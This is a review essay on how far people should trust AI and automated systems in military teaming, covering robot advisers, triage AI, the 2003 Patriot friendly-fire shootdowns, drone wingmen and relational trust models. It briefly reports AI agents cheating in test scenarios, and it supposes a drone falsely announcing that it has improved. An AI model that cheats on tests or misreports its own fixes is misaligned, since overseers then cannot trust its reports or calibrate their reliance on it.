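Unlike the AIs in these studies, the one tested in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) adjusted to people as it worked. Students guided a simulated soldier through 40 sites in a town where gunmen might be hiding. At each site, a robot adviser recommended either sending in an armored robot for protection, which took about 15 seconds, or going in without it and risking injury.

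The right advice depends on how much the person values health compared with time. Let *w* be the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on time. In a simulation that the same researchers describe in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), an injury and a deployment each cost 10 points before weighting. Sending in the armored robot is then worthwhile if the chance of a threat is above

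(1 − *w*) / *w*.

A cautious person with a *w* of 0.8 should send it whenever the chance is above 25%, while someone with a *w* of 0.6 should send it only when the chance is above 67%. At a site with a 50% chance, the first would send it and the second would not, even though both understood the risk perfectly.

The adviser estimated *w* from the student's choices, giving more weight to values of *w* that made those choices likely. One version adopted the estimate as its own, another used it only to predict the student's trust and behavior, and a third assumed that the student shared its values. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the adviser started with a good estimate based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, it started with no information about what people valued.

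| Average result | Assumes shared values | Learns but keeps its own | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
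| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the student's values significantly raised trust only when the adviser started with no information about them. When it started with a good estimate, it had little left to learn, and students were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the one that assumed shared values. The researchers suspect that its small adjustments made it seem unpredictable.

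Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though the performance score weighted health and time by each student's own stated preferences, which should have favored an adviser that shared them. With 24 students, the second experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, but the researchers attribute the result to students usually having enough information to decide for themselves. If so, trust rose largely because the adviser recommended what the students were going to do anyway.

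Knowing a partner's values can still help a team. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes an experiment in which teams earned less and completed fewer tasks when a robot misjudged whether its partner liked taking risks. To coordinate with a person, a robot may therefore need to know their attitude to risk without having to adopt it.

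In the simulation, trust was generally low when the person and the adviser were both extremely cautious, even though they shared values. The adviser recommended protection because it was sensible on average, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and protection seemed like a waste of time whenever a building turned out to be empty.

### When the medic and the machine share a bias

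ITM focuses on decisions with no single right answer, but some answers can still be wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A medic who treats a lightly injured comrade before a badly injured enemy breaks this rule. An AI that copies the medic breaks it too, even though their alignment score would be very high.

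Matching the machine to the medic also removes a useful second opinion. Suppose that a medic handles 100 cases in which the less sympathetic patient needs care more urgently, and wrongly puts that patient second in 20 of them. An AI that errs in 10% of cases, independently of the medic, would disagree with the medic on about 18 of those 20, giving the medic a reason to look again. An AI that reproduces the medic's choices would not disagree on any of them, yet if ITM's hypothesis is right, the medic will be more willing to delegate to it.

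The loss matters more when nobody reviews the decisions. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, which builds AIs for the program, describes the phase that began in April 2025 as enabling "human-off-the-loop" delegation.

Sharing a medic's values also doesn't make a machine competent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that someone deciding rationally whether to delegate weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Suppose one AI shares a medic's priorities in 95% of cases and assesses injuries correctly in 70%, while another shares them in 80% and assesses injuries correctly in 95%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the first gets both right in about 67% of cases and the second in 76%, so a medic who considered only shared priorities would choose the worse one.

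DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide* describes the program's goal as AI that "we're willing to trust" and would not be foolish to trust. DARPA (2023) assigned experts to advise on ethical, legal and social questions. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalization could amplify bias. For example, an AI might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority because its user cares strongly about quality of life. They argue that medical doctrine and ethical standards must therefore limit personalization. An AI could follow a medic's preferences when two patients have equally urgent needs, but not when one is clearly in greater danger.

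This is a sensible principle, but it conflicts with how the program tries to build trust. An AI that followed doctrine would depart from a biased medic's preferences in exactly the cases where the bias does harm. Under ITM's hypothesis, the medic would then be less willing to delegate to it. The experiments Cohn and colleagues report did not test this trade-off.

Another possible safeguard is to model the AI on a better decision-maker. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes AIs aligned with "trusted humans", and Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners. But the trials matched the AI to whoever was deciding whether to delegate. A novice might reject an AI based on an excellent surgeon because the surgeon's priorities differ from the novice's. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025)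 acknowledged that the program still needed "to understand what to align to".

Researchers could test the doctrinal safeguard by giving medics three AIs: one that copies their priorities, one that copies them within the limits of doctrine, and one that follows doctrine alone. Independent clinicians would mark clearly unacceptable decisions, and the researchers would plant some errors in the assessment of injuries. They could then measure how much the limits reduce delegation, and whether medics delegate more of the bad decisions when the AI copies their priorities.

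## Air combat and air defence: trust where errors kill

An air defense crew may have less than a minute to decide whether an object on its radar is an enemy missile. That question has a right answer, unlike the question of which patient to treat first, on which two good medics can disagree. In 2003, US Army Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The US Air Force now plans to send pilots into combat beside armed drones, and it has to work out how far the pilots should trust the drones.

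### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software and launches missiles to intercept them. *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist Hawley (2017), describes two modes: semi-automatic, in which the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its developers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception.

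The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that by 2003 Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and the Army trained crews to trust the software. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) quotes a description of the prevailing culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot air defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power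 without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, and the missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (UK Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

The Ministry of Defence says that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. A minute might be enough to question the classification, but 10 seconds leaves little time to do anything except accept it.

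Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone had double-checked. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's defense ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

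Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, treat both cases as overtrust. They argue that the operators had the time and the means to question the tracks and stop the missiles, but had learned to trust the system instead. Overtrust explains the Tornado case better than the F/A-18 case. The officer in the F/A-18 case gave an order without realizing that it would make the system fire, so he had not decided to rely on Patriot's judgment, and a trust questionnaire would not have revealed his misunderstanding. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

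### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board counts nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight were successful and the ninth probably was. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Hawley calculates that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%. A crew could therefore be right to believe that Patriot almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, and still be far too confident when it reports one. If there are *m* real missiles and *f* false reports, the chance that a given report is real is

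*m* / (*m* + *f*).

With nine real missiles and two false reports, 82% of the missile reports are correct. In an attack by 900 missiles with the same two false reports, 99.8% would be correct. The software and its error rate for aircraft are the same in both cases, but a crew should trust its reports much more in the second. This is why the Defense Science Board considered the automatic design suitable for heavy missile attacks and a poor match for Iraq. To calibrate crews' trust, a designer would have to tell them how much friendly traffic there was as well as how accurate the software was.

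Failing to fire can also kill. Razin and Alexander recall that 28 US soldiers died in a barracks in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 war when Patriot did not engage an incoming missile. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves no time to get permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. The military had gone from relying on Patriot too much to hardly relying on it at all, and both times it failed to distinguish situations where the software was likely to be right from those where it wasn't.

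### Would an attribute model have warned the designers?

Performance is the most obviously relevant of the seven IMPACTS attributes, but the Army hardly needed a model to identify it. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews were not told about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could. Hawley had also warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and his conversations with the system's developers had no effect.

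Adaptivity might have been more informative, because it would have drawn attention to the breadth of the criteria. Criteria that could catch any anti-radiation missile in the world seemed like a strength, but they were dangerous with many friendly aircraft in the air. The automatic mode also gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement once it had begun. A separate permission to fire, like the one the Authority Pathway requires, would have prevented an order to get ready from becoming an order to shoot.

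The closest of the six AAT dimensions to this failure is a synchronized mental model, because the officer's understanding of "ready" differed from how the software used the term. But the AATS measures whether people feel that they and the machine understand the situation in the same way. He presumably felt that until the missile launched, so a high score would have been falsely reassuring. A better test would have been to ask crews to predict what Patriot would do after each of a series of orders, then compare their predictions with what it did.

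Benevolence would have been no help either. Crews had every reason to believe that Patriot's designers wanted to protect them.

Many of the causes also lay outside the machine, and a designer could not have fixed them by improving the software. The British inquiry found eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and only one, the classification criteria, was part of Patriot's software. The others included the rules of engagement, the crew's training, misleading instructions to pilots and an air route planned without regard to where the batteries were. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.

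### Pilots who see themselves as parents

The Air Force's planned wingmen are Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), semi-autonomous armed drones that fly with crewed fighters. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 of them ready for combat by the end of the decade.

Lopez, Textor and colleagues interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (2023). The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behavior, so an unethical act might not reduce their trust in it. Once they felt it had matured, the same act probably would. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could. They would also expect it to show that it was improving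 or planned to improve.

This differs from models that calculate trust from a machine's record, where a failure counts the same however mature the machine seems. It may be reasonable to forgive a machine that is still learning, if somebody corrects the fault. But a pilot who feels like a parent to the machine may excuse a fault that will recur in combat. Believing that a machine has matured could be just as risky, since a drone can complete hundreds of successful flights without ever meeting an enemy who jams its sensors.

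Designers could also easily exploit the desire for signs of improvement by accident. They could program a drone to announce that it has learned from its mistake whether or not anyone has changed the software. The announcement would help people calibrate their trust only if it depended on the drone passing a test it had previously failed.

The fourteen interviews show that trust may depend on who the pilot thinks is responsible for an error, which neither the AAT dimensions nor the IMPACTS attributes include. They cannot show how common the pilots' attitudes are, and pilots may not react to a real failure as they expect to.

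### A simulated mission with four drones

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator, where they used a tablet to control four collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) drones and tried to find and destroy enemy air defenses. Half were military pilots with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and the rest had little or no flying experience. Each mission had five radar contacts, a mix of real targets and decoys. The system combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and participants were supposed to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the data from each drone.

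Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. The recommendations were all good in one mission and all bad in another. In a third, the first three were good and the last two bad, and in the remaining one, the first three were bad and the last two good. (The paper's table of conditions gives a different pattern for two of the missions, but the results fit this description better.) In two of the missions, participants also had to avoid hostile boats. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 as often as they liked, with a reminder after 45 seconds.

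Average trust was 3.82 in the missions that were good or started well and 2.37 in those that were bad or started badly. In the better missions, people also followed more of the recommendations and identified more contacts correctly. So trust changed in the right direction when the system's accuracy changed.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, because a change in accuracy partway through a mission did not significantly alter it. If so, a pilot might continue to trust a system that had started to fail. But their comparison used each mission's average trust, and three of the five contacts came before the change, so a later drop in trust could be hard to detect. Missions that started well also had more good recommendations in total than those that started badly, so the order of good and bad recommendations was not the only difference.

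They also report that higher trust led to better performance when the recommendations were good. Trust on a questionnaire given after each mission correlated with correct identification (.41) and with following recommendations (.48). However, accurate recommendations would raise both trust and performance, so the correlations do not show that making pilots more trusting would help them. The ratings participants gave during the missions had no significant relationship with performance. Both researchers work for CAE, which funded the study and built the interface.

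### Doctrine, training and permissions

In a 2026 demonstration described by Airforce Technology, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 drone, a stand-in for a CCA, during a 3.5-hour flight. The Air Force planned to follow it with more flight tests and with tactics and procedures for working with such drones. In July, the service announced that a CCA prototype had fired an air-to-air missile without a live warhead for the first time, according to Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). These demonstrations show that the radio links, software and weapons can work together, but not when a pilot should rely on them.

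To build trust in AI, the Air Force is looking largely to changes in its own organization. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Collins (2026) describes a workforce plan to give everyone in the service a basic knowledge of AI in *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force*. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until 2025, recommends repeated practice in simulators, where pilots can fight far more battles than they could in the air, followed by large exercises. He worries that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat.

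Practice, unlike a friendlier interface, gives pilots a chance to learn what the drones do well and badly. But pilots can become comfortable with the drones without learning when to trust them. The Army's doctrine and training for Patriot, for example, built too much trust in the system. Simulator sessions would be most useful if they included convincing failures and scored pilots on when they overruled the drones, as well as on whether they won.

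Permissions limit how much people rely on a machine without changing how much they trust it. If a pilot trusts a drone too much, the drone is safer when it needs the pilot's approval to release a weapon, provided the pilot has time to consider the request. The restrictions on Patriot after the F/A-18 incident show the drawback of such limits when there isn't time.

In Military Times' *'Let the AI do it'* (2026), Kendall says that AI should decide whom to kill once it is better at this than people, but adds that "you got to be confident of that." He gives the example of a rifle range with pop-up targets, where he can easily imagine AI being perfect. A range is a poor guide to combat, because its targets do not change their appearance to fool the shooter.

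### The Pentagon's center for calibrated trust

In 2023, the Pentagon established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people work with them. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe their Army laboratory's part in this work, which is to develop standards for testing and measuring soldiers' calibrated trust in weapons that use AI.

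Researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. Soldiers completed questionnaires before and after training and again after using the weapons. The researchers also held focus groups and recorded soldiers as they planned, carried out and reviewed missions. In a virtual environment based on the real exercises, the researchers measured performance and how much soldiers relied on weapons with different levels of autonomy.

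Existing questionnaires seemed too general for battle, so the laboratory wrote its own. Soldiers say whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. As in the AAT model, they judge whether a machine seems like a teammate, but here they do so for particular jobs. A soldier might trust a robot to guard a flank but not to tell friend from enemy.

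The first results were disappointing. A factor analysis of answers from three of the events found four factors: whether the weapon worked and followed the plan, danger and negligence, how the weapon compared with a soldier, and one that made little sense. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing. The three events also involved only 67 soldiers, a small sample for factor analysis.

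A standard for calibration would also have to include a measure of how well the weapon performs. The live firing could have provided both measures, because three groups of soldiers used a drone that performed at different levels of success. The firing ended when all three drones broke. One of the armed robots also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it completed a round of practice. As of the 2025 paper, the laboratory was still analyzing its data.

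### Why laboratory findings transfer poorly

About half of the recommendations in the CCA simulation were bad, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. In combat, dangerous errors may be too rare for a crew to see one before it causes harm. Razin and Alexander report that the Army had tested Patriot on hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories before the war. Even 300 error-free trials would not have ruled out an error rate of 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after *n* error-free trials is roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a rate as high as two in 41,000, the Army would have needed about 61,500 error-free trials. Those trials would also have had to resemble the war, and many real flights had features missing from the tests.

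People also become worse at catching errors when errors are rare. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A two-hour experiment with frequent errors keeps people more alert than this, so it will probably overestimate how often a crew would notice a mistake.

Enemies create a different problem because they can choose the situations a machine faces. Suppose a drone correctly identifies 98% of ordinary contacts but only 20% of a certain type of decoy. If these decoys make up 2% of the contacts in a test, the drone's overall accuracy is about 96%. If an enemy learns of the weakness and makes the decoys half of all contacts, accuracy drops to 59%. Pilots whose trust matched the test results would then trust the drone far too much. Konaev and colleagues warn that an attacker can also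 corrupt the data from which a system learns, or alter an image in ways people cannot see so that software misidentifies a turtle as a gun.

An enemy could also try to destroy trust that a machine deserves. Two mistakes were enough to take Patriot out of action in 2003, so an opponent who could cause a few false alarms might do the same without attacking a launcher. Enemies may instead push commanders to rely more on machines. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports experts' concern about fast, reckless enemy AI agents that operate with less oversight. A commander facing such agents might remove human checks to keep up.

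Time pressure limits how designers can use laboratory results about explanations, because a display that helps people judge a recommendation when they have several minutes may be useless to a crew with 10 seconds. It also makes trust harder to measure. In the CCA simulation, reminders to rate trust came after 45 seconds without a rating, so an entire Patriot engagement could begin and end between two ratings.

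In laboratory studies, one unreliable drone can lower people's trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, who developed the AAT model with Wynne, told PsyPost that this was relevant to the Air Force. In the version carried by Nordot, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, he added that it was unclear whether such effects would appear in more realistic tasks with actual operators.

Finally, software updates may change how an aircraft behaves after a pilot has learned to trust it. At a roundtable covered by Military Times, Kendall described a flight in an AI-controlled F-16 whose testers would run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day. Each adjustment may improve the aircraft on average while making it worse in a situation where the pilot has come to rely on it. Razin and Alexander therefore argue that testers must assess trust continuously. Updates may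 also fail to fix the problems they target. When the Army tested new Patriot software and command arrangements designed to prevent a repeat of 2003, Hawley found that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common.

Replacing one language model with another could also change how a machine behaves. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan found that the rate at which AI agents cheated across 25 test scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. People may not notice such a difference if both models sound fluent.

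## Models that place trust in the working relationship

The main alternatives to the AAT model, IMPACTS and the capability formulas are relational models, which start with the work that a person and a machine share rather than with the machine itself. In these models, trust depends on what the partners need from each other and how they respond to each other, so people may trust the same machine more in one working arrangement than in another.

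### Managing trust through interdependence

In a 2021 book chapter, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw extended the theory of Mayer and colleagues, in which people judge another party's ability, benevolence and integrity before taking a risk. In their version, partners also manage trust as they work. A pilot with a drone wingman can let it guard her on a quiet part of the route, correct it if necessary, and then decide how much more to trust it with, so she doesn't have to decide before take-off whether to trust it with her life.

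Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues write in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* that this kind of exploration requires a machine that is observable, predictable and directable. The pilot must be able to see what the drone is doing, anticipate its next move and change its course. Directability is mutual, so the drone should also be able to influence the pilot, for example by warning her away from a threat.

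Designers therefore need to know where the partners depend on each other. A dependency is required if neither can do the task alone, and optional if they could work separately but do better together. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* extends an earlier method for mapping these dependencies by adding the factors that make a partner trustworthy in a given situation, such as competence, willingness and outside conditions. Its developers evaluated it with expert interviews and a focus group, which can show whether designers find it useful but not whether it improves trust.

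A simple calculation shows why directability matters for safety. If a drone makes a dangerous mistake on a share *q* of missions, and the pilot corrects a share *d* of those mistakes in time, the share of missions with an uncorrected mistake is

*q* × (1 − *d*).

A drone that errs on 5% of missions and is hard to redirect (*d* = 0.2) leaves uncorrected mistakes on 4% of them. One that errs on 10% but is easy to redirect (*d* = 0.8) leaves them on 2%. The second drone's advantage depends on having time to intervene. A Patriot crew with 10 seconds to act would correct few mistakes by either machine, so reliability would matter more.

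### Trust that grows from repeated exchanges

John Lee, who co-wrote *Trust in Automation*, and Erin Chiou proposed another relational model in 2021. In their model, trust develops as a person and a machine repeatedly act and respond to the results. They argue that designers should aim to support this process through the machine's responsivity, rather than to maximize trust or even calibrate it. They define responsivity as "the degree to which the automation effectively adapts to the person and situation".

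Chiou and Lee describe each encounter by the choices each partner has and how each partner's outcome depends on what the other does. This lets them distinguish coordination from cooperation. Partners who want the same thing only have to coordinate, by timing and arranging their actions, while partners whose goals differ have to cooperate, which may mean that one gives something up. A partner who helps at some sacrifice to itself passes what psychologists call a strain test, and people tend to trust it more afterwards.

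It is unclear what a strain test means for a machine. A pilot may trust a drone more after it leaves its own target to protect them, even though the drone has no interests of its own to give up and the loss falls on whoever wanted the target found.

The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of *Human-AI Teaming*, largely adopts this view. The committee concluded that researchers had neglected the organizations around human-AI teams and had defined trust too narrowly, as whatever makes people rely on a machine or comply with it. It recommended also measuring cooperation and studying whether people can direct a machine, not just understand it.

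The committee also questioned the assumption that teammates share a goal. People may distrust an AI, even one that performs well, when it acts on information they don't have. For example, a drone might turn away from a pilot's target because another aircraft has seen civilians there. This looks like a fault or disobedience to the pilot. A way to exchange reasons and agree on a new plan might resolve the disagreement, but a higher reliability score would not.

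The National Academies acknowledge limits in Chiou and Lee's model. It covers one person and one machine, so it does not explain how trust or distrust spreads through a larger team. Giving up calibration as the goal is also risky when errors can be fatal, because a machine can adapt smoothly to its partner and still be wrong, and the partner needs to know when that happens.

### A robot that cannot finish its search

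Suppose a robot is searching a smoke-filled warehouse while a firefighter searches the offices next door. The robot's battery is failing, and the robot may have to hand over the rest of its search. The table shows what each model would lead a designer to build.

| Model | Design for the handover |
|---|---|
| AAT | The robot explains the problem in natural speech and presents the search as a shared task |
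| IMPACTS | The robot reports its battery level, its reasons and its uncertainty promptly, and adjusts to the firefighter's workload |
| Capability model | The robot estimates who is more likely to complete each room and assigns the rooms accordingly |
| Johnson and Bradshaw | The firefighter can see the problem coming, check which rooms are done, and accept, delay or refuse the handover |
| Chiou and Lee | The robot times its request to suit what she is doing, and learns from how earlier handovers went |

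The timing of the request shows what the relational models add. The firefighter needs four minutes to finish the office she is in and two more to reach the warehouse. If the robot says nothing until it stops, the search is delayed by six minutes. A warning six minutes ahead prevents the delay. But if the battery lasts after all, she wastes four minutes walking there and back. With a probability *p* that the battery fails, an early warning saves time on average if

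6*p* > 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above 40%. Now suppose she is carrying a casualty, and a needless interruption would cost 14 minutes. The threshold rises to 14/20, or 70%. If the chance of failure is 50%, the robot should ask for help in the first case and wait in the second, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

The AAT model would not lead a designer to notice this difference, because a warmly worded request can still come at a terrible moment. IMPACTS might, since its adaptivity attribute includes monitoring the person's workload. Attribute and relational models therefore differ partly in emphasis. A designer who starts with the firefighter's needs is more likely to think of letting her refuse the handover, or of having the stranded robot light her way out. Neither kind of model supplies the 40% or 70% figures, which come from walking times and the consequences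 of delay. A designer would have to measure both.

### Should designers try to build a teammate?

Researchers still disagree about whether a machine should be a teammate at all. A set of essays, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), appeared in the June 2026 issue of a leading human-factors journal.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, is the best-known advocate of treating AI as a tool rather than a teammate. According to McCarthy, he wants AI "supertools" that combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control. He thinks people should preview what the tool will do, start it themselves and manage it as it runs. He worries that talk of teammates encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do best, and obscures who is responsible. Advait Sarkar, who also prefers "tool", points out that nobody talks about a carpenter collaborating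 with a hammer.

Defenders of "teammate" reply that the word does not imply human likeness, and that those who prefer to treat machines as tools rely on easy examples, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation. Previewing every action works well with a camera, but a missile defense crew may not have time for it.

Other critics are more concerned about misplaced trust. In *Can AI Make the Team* (Communications of the ACM), computer scientist Oren Etzioni objects that calling AI a partner anthropomorphizes it, when only its answers matter. Sedlakova (2026) argues that human terms such as "understanding" and "caring" create misleading expectations of what AI can do, because they often describe simulated patterns of conversation. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on decision support and identifies a "fluency trap", in which smooth interaction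 increases trust without improving decisions.

Etzioni's claim is too strong in the firefighter's case, because the firefighter also needs the robot to ask for help at the right time. The fluency trap is more serious, but renaming the machine won't remove it. A machine is just as fluent when its manual calls it a tool, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the assigned label had little effect on how people saw an AI. The critics have a better case against designs that imitate a caring colleague than against the word "teammate".

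Some researchers reject the choice between "tool" and "teammate." *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) finds both terms misleading for AI agents in the workplace, because "tool" implies that an organization can carry on as before, while "teammate" implies that person and agent are equals. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" and applies the idea to missile defense, among other fields. McCarthy describes a third camp that avoids such labels and studies how well the person and machine perform together, which gives designers useful results whatever the machine is called. In a study of chemical compounds by Duros and colleagues, human chemists were right about 66% of the time and the machine about 72%, but the machine reached about 76% when human intuition guided its data-gathering.

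### People may see a teammate anyway

McCarthy's advice to assume that users will see the machine as a teammate is also a reply to the critics. People readily attribute minds and intentions to machines, some more than others. McCarthy therefore recommends measuring how much users see a machine as a teammate, and suggests using the AATS questionnaire in experiments that vary the machine's features. On this view, even designers who never wanted to build a teammate need the questionnaire to detect whether users see one anyway, which could lead them to trust the machine too much.

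The argument is sound, but most people in the 2019 qualitative study and in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment did not report seeing a teammate. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Knowledge workers approach conversational AI as a tool but interact with it in ways that resemble dealing with a person. What they say about the relationship often differs from how they behave.

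This is a problem for both the AATS and its critics. Someone could give a machine a low score for teammate-likeness and still defer to it as they would to a trusted colleague. Designers who want to detect misplaced trust would have to observe behavior, such as whether people stop checking the machine's answers after a friendly exchange.

### Separating ability, experience and responsibility

A paper that ten researchers presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026 explains why the two sides often talk past each other. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, an account by the German research center where two of them work, describes three perspectives:

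- *functional*: what the system does, and how independently
- *experiential*: how people perceive it and behave toward it
- *normative*: what role it should have, and who is accountable for decisions.

The answers can differ for the same system, as they did for Patriot, which is much older than the AI assistants the researchers had in mind. Functionally, Patriot could fire in automatic mode unless someone stopped it. Its crews experienced it as a system to trust without question. Normatively, the Army still held people responsible. A designer could have seen the danger in this combination without deciding whether Patriot was a tool or a teammate.

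The AAT model covers only the experiential perspective. Shneiderman's argument about responsibility is mostly normative, so a high AATS score cannot refute it. The BritCHI paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, but designers can use its distinction as a practical check. If people experience a machine as a colleague who will catch their mistakes, and the machine has no function for catching them, the designer has to change either the machine or how people experience it.

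### Have the relational models been tested any better?

Verhagen and colleagues directly tested Johnson and Bradshaw's claim that interdependence helps people calibrate trust. Eighty people worked with a simulated robot to find disaster victims, clear obstacles and carry the victims to safety. Each person worked in one of four arrangements. In the first, both partners could do everything alone. In the second, the robot cleared obstacles and the person carried victims. In the third, joint actions were optional but four times as fast. In the fourth, joint actions were compulsory.

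The robot also gave three pieces of advice about approaching rain. It was right, then wrong, then right again, and it apologized for the mistake. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after learning how each piece of advice had turned out. The last column shows how closely trust followed the robot's cumulative accuracy, which was 100%, 50% and 67% after the first, second and third pieces of advice.

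| Arrangement | Trust after right advice | After wrong advice | After right advice again | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | .42 |
| Separate roles | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | .40 |
| Optional joint action | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | .60 |
| Required joint action | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | .69 |

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint action makes calibration more accurate. They also found that only the two groups with joint actions did not regain their original level of trust. But those groups started with higher trust, and trust did not differ significantly between the four groups at any of the three points.

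A correlation also shows only that trust rises and falls with accuracy, not that it is at the right level. Suppose a rating of 1 means expecting the advice always to be wrong, and 5 means expecting it always to be right. If trust should equal the robot's record so far, the ideal ratings are 5, 3 and 3.7. Average trust in the two joint-action groups then differed from the ideal by a mean of 0.31 and 0.36 points, compared with 0.45 and 0.49 in the other two groups. But one correct forecast is weak evidence that a robot is always right. Under the more cautious formula (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2), where *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures, the ideal ratings are 3.7, 3.0 and 3.4. All four groups are then about 0.26 points from the ideal, and the advantage of joint action disappears.

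The experiment also separated interdependence from the evidence about trustworthiness, because everyone received the same three forecasts however they shared the rescue work. How they shared it had no detectable effect on whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Johnson and Bradshaw propose that people learn about a machine by depending on it for the task, so a better test would have had the robot make mistakes while lifting or clearing.

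Responsivity is at an earlier stage. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, acknowledge that the relational view needs testable, falsifiable measures. They propose five criteria: the machine has what it needs to do its job, anticipates the person's needs, divides tasks clearly, understands the context, and puts shared goals first. The last criterion could reduce trust, because the machine is supposed to follow the commander's goals even when they conflict with those of the person beside it.

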